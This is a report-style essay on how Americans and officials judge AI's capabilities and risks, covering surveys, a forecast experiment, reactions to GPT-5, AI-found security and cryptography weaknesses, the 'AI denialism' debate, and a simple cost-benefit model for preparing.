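*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys, all of which found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In Pew's survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one. The ratio was about two to one in 2021, when Pew described AI slightly differently. In an AP-NORC poll (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

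Quinnipiac University found in September that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development. Asking about that trade-off is a better test of what people want than asking whether they are worried.

Quinnipiac's March survey measured both doubt about AI and demand for regulation. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 76% of respondents were sceptical of AI's accuracy and 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. These figures add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents held both views.

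We regulate unreliable cars and unsafe medicines because they work badly, and someone who thinks chatbots make things up has good reason to want rules for their use in hospitals. Doubting AI's accuracy is also a narrower judgement than denying that it can do difficult things. In the same Quinnipiac University survey, a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, so many people had noticed the progress.

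Believing in AI's abilities may increase demand for restrictions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people who wanted the government to restrict AI were especially likely to expect it to take jobs. The survey can't show which opinion came first. Belief can also lead to resignation. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night, and there was nothing he could do to control it.

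The weaker connection seems to be between wanting action and getting it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. But in the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and those people don't know whom to vote for. It is also easy to tell a pollster that safety is important, and none of these figures measures how many people would change their vote over it.

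### Telling people that AI will arrive sooner

If people fail to act because powerful AI seems distant, telling them it is close should make them want more protection. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many occupations by 2026, 2030 or 2060, respectively, and a control group read no forecast.

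UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) found that shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about job loss, and did not increase support for limiting automation, paying for retraining or introducing a universal basic income. Menon and Zhang also combined the three groups that had read a forecast and compared them with the control group. The forecast readers were more concerned about unemployment but wanted much the same policies.

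Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss in the experiment, according to UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. Accounts of the experiment sometimes say that shorter timelines raised worry slightly, and the press release also says this near the top, before explaining the 2060 result further down.

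If that is right, it is a small example of discounting, since the most urgent warning was less effective because people didn't believe it. But the experiment didn't test this explanation, and one forecast can reach statistical significance while the others narrowly miss it even if their effects don't really differ. The experiment also dealt only with jobs, and people who read that AI could break into a power station might respond differently.

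A few paragraphs in a survey also give people much less exposure to AI than a year of news does. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. In samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 6 points.

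Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but the timing suggests that one visible advance served as a warning. The advance was a product that officials could try for themselves, rather than a forecast.

The officials wanted regulation but were not ready for it. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52% did not. Most thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Nearly half thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their community, and 76% supported retraining, but 58% opposed a universal basic income. An official can take AI seriously and still lack staff who understand it or a policy that voters would accept.

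### Washington after GPT-5

The clearest case of an official using a disappointing AI result to argue for less urgency followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Many people thought the model was a smaller step than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

In his post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces, he argued against the prediction that one leading model would start to improve itself and leave all the others behind. Instead, he wrote, the best models were performing about equally well and companies kept overtaking one another. He added that he did not mean to deny the progress. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that the race was highly dynamic and "this could change".

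So Sacks was not dismissing AI's achievements. His evidence weakened the claim that one company was already pulling far ahead of the others, but it had little bearing on how fast they were all advancing, because five companies can approach a dangerous capability together.

His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further and wrote that imminent AGI had been a distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* that people who dismiss imminent AGI often mean AGI within a very short period, but then make policy as if it were decades away. Ruling out AGI in the near term need not make it much less likely within a decade. Suppose, for illustration, that someone had put the chance of AGI at 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by 2035. If 2026 ended without AGI, the chance of AGI by 2035 would fall only to (50 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about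 44%.

Commentators immediately worried about the effect on policy. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that preparing for powerful AI would seem less urgent, and *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* warned that Washington might wrongly conclude that progress had stalled and make bad decisions. These were forecasts, and it is hard to find a decision that the launch changed. The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That was two weeks before GPT-5 came out, so the launch can't have caused the plan.

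It seems more likely that the launch gave officials another argument for what they already wanted to do. They kept their position when the news about AI changed. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Sacks was still warning that pessimism could cost America the AI race. By October, according to the AP, President Trump was resisting a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. Someone who makes that argument has to believe that AI is powerful, since a weak technology would not be worth racing China for.

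OpenAI had also helped create the disappointment. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, recalls that Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that by August he was saying the term wasn't useful. Transformer points out that OpenAI might have avoided the bad headlines if it had named its earlier o3 model GPT-5, even though the models would have been the same. Readers who judged the speed of AI progress by the gap between a product and its publicity were therefore partly responding to how OpenAI had named and promoted its models.

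### Security flaws and official tests

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and said it would not release the model to the public. Some commentators called this marketing. Their suspicion was fair, because a company that warns that its product is dangerously capable is also advertising it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model that month. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. But it did show that the rise in ability was real, and anyone who had dismissed the announcement purely as marketing should then have changed their mind.

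Governments and companies did respond. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). By November, organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026) that such patching can itself cause failures, and that the US director of national intelligence blamed patching for an outage at the National Security Agency.

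Officials moved faster over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They told the US government first. They named no algorithms and kept their techniques secret, so outsiders could not check the claim as they had checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

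Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026). A sceptic who remembered the ten Erdős problems that GPT-5 had supposedly solved might well have suspected another inflated announcement, but the agency has no AI model to sell. Neither the agency nor the companies saw an immediate threat to the public, so the confirmation didn't justify panic.

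On December 2, three days before the companies' statement, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. Nobody had to persuade the public first, because a few specialists could judge the finding and had the authority to tell others what to do, as Grace's person in a vest does.

They could also direct people to new cryptographic standards, which the US government had published in 2024 after years of work because it feared that quantum computers would one day break the old ones. Nobody knew when such a computer would arrive, or whether it would. Governments can evidently prepare for an uncertain technology without a clear signal that it is close, and in this case the preparation proved useful against a different threat.

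Cryptography is close to a best case, though, because engineers know how to replace an algorithm. Nobody has a tested way to replace the income of a town whose main employer no longer needs clerks.

### The dispute over "AI denialism"

Some journalists think that critics on the political left have made themselves irrelevant by dismissing AI. Singal, in *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, calls this denialism. His example is a suggestion by Emily Bender that the writer Robert Wright should consult a librarian, rather than use AI, to get a first understanding of why Rome fell. Singal thinks that Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna let moral outrage about AI affect their judgement of how useful it is. (He apologised to librarians for having made their work sound like typing words into a catalogue.)

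Singal argues that AI's effect on jobs and society depends on how many tasks a computer can do as well as a paid person, whether or not it really thinks. He lists coding, translation, copy-editing and several others. He adds that people on the left worry most about the concentration of power, so they should be the ones studying a technology that could concentrate it. Casey Newton made a similar case in "The phony comforts of AI skepticism", a December 2024 essay in his newsletter *Platformer*. He thought that critics who dwell on AI's limits were overlooking the dangers of its capabilities.

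Osita Nwanevu, a political writer, argued against Singal that it matters whether AI can think, because the answer helps determine whether AI will be a doctor or only a tool for doctors. He is right that this difference would change how many people lose their jobs, but a hospital can settle which it is by testing the system on new patients.

The essayist Freddie deBoer asked which of his doubts were supposed to be denialism. He wrote that models still invent facts, which may keep them out of work where mistakes are dangerous. He added that small practical problems have ruined many predictions about new technology, and that the internet never produced the growth people expected. These arguments concern how quickly businesses will use AI and what they will gain. They are discounting in this report's sense, and a government that ignored them would plan badly.

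Another of deBoer's claims has aged poorly. He wrote that even enthusiasts now admit that the scaling "laws", the regular improvement developers get from adding data and computing power, are broken. In November 2026, METR calculated from OpenAI's own records that the text-prediction error of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. If deBoer still expected progress to stall because scaling had broken down, he would be moving toward denial.

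Critics also complain that Newton caricatured them. Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, replied by listing different kinds of sceptic, many of whom think AI is both real and risky. Gary Marcus, who doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that the country needed an agency to regulate AI. Bender and Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* (2025) that hype helps companies sell poor products and draws attention away from people those products already harm. A law about superintelligence would not help, for example, an Arkansas woman who lost more than 20 hours of weekly care after a faulty calculation.

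People's views on AI's abilities don't determine whether they want regulation. For example, Marcus and Bender doubt much of what the companies say about their models and want stricter rules, while Sacks praises the progress and wants fewer rules.

Those views probably affect which rules people want. Someone who thinks of AI as an unreliable text generator will ask for labels, accuracy checks and protection for writers. They are less likely to ask how a company would stop an agent that had broken into another company's network. Dismissing AI gains could therefore leave a country with plenty of AI laws but no plan for capable agents, and polls that ask only whether people want "more regulation" would not measure this. Hype can misdirect attention the opposite way, toward an imagined future machine and away from the software that already decides who gets care.

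Singal and Newton may also be right that critics who dismiss AI lose influence over it, but neither has shown this. A researcher could test the claim by comparing how often lawmakers consult critics whose predictions about AI were accurate with how often they consult critics whose predictions failed.

### When preparing is worth the cost

A simple calculation shows when discounting would change a decision. Let p be the probability of a harmful event, L the loss if it happens and nobody has prepared, and C the cost of preparing. If preparation would prevent the whole loss, it is worth the money when

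p × L > C

Preparation usually prevents only part of the loss. If it prevents a fraction r, the condition becomes p × r × L > C, so preparing makes sense when p is greater than C / (r × L).

Suppose a group of hospitals would lose $100 million if attackers used AI to break into its records. Better security would cost $10 million and prevent half of the loss. The hospitals should buy it if they think the chance of an attack is above 10 / (0.5 × 100), or 20%. These numbers are invented, but they let us compare the two kinds of mistake:

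| Actual chance of an attack | Chance the managers believe | What they do | Average cost of the mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 30% | Prepare | None |
| 30% | 15% | Wait | $5 million |
| 60% | 30% | Prepare | None |
| 10% | 5% | Wait | None |
| 10% | 30% | Prepare | $5 million |

In three of the rows the managers believe half the true figure, but this costs them money in only one. Discounting matters when it pushes a probability below the threshold, and overclaiming does the same damage by pushing one above it. In the last row the managers spend $10 million to avoid an average loss of $5 million, and that money could have paid for nurses.

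Overclaiming can also make people discount later warnings, and they may be right to. Suppose a serious danger exists in one year out of ten, and a company warns about it in 90% of those years. If the company also gives a false warning in 5% of safe years, the chance of danger after a warning is 67%, and the hospitals should prepare. If it gives false warnings in half of all safe years, the chance is only 17%, which is below their threshold. The hospitals would be right to ignore the warning, but in one such case out of six they would be unprepared for a real danger, and whoever issued the false warnings would be partly to blame.

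When the possible loss is very large, the threshold is so low that most disagreements about AI's abilities don't change the decision. If the same $10 million could prevent half of a $10 billion loss, it would be worth spending at any probability of that loss above 0.2%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% should both spend the money. This may be why so many people who are unsure about AI still support safety standards. A person can be "somewhat concerned" about human survival, as 35% of Quinnipiac's respondents were, and still think the danger quite unlikely.

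Anyone can use the same arithmetic to justify almost anything by making up a large enough loss, so L and r need as much scrutiny as p. Showing that a particular law would prevent half of a catastrophe is often much harder than imagining the catastrophe. Preparing for one danger also uses money and staff that a government could have used against another.

Governments can also take some steps now and leave others until there is more evidence. The hospitals could spend perhaps $1 million on listing which of their systems use old encryption, and agree in writing to replace that encryption as soon as a national security agency confirms a weakness. Managers who disagree about AI could still agree on that plan, provided they choose the condition for replacement before anyone knows whether it will be met.
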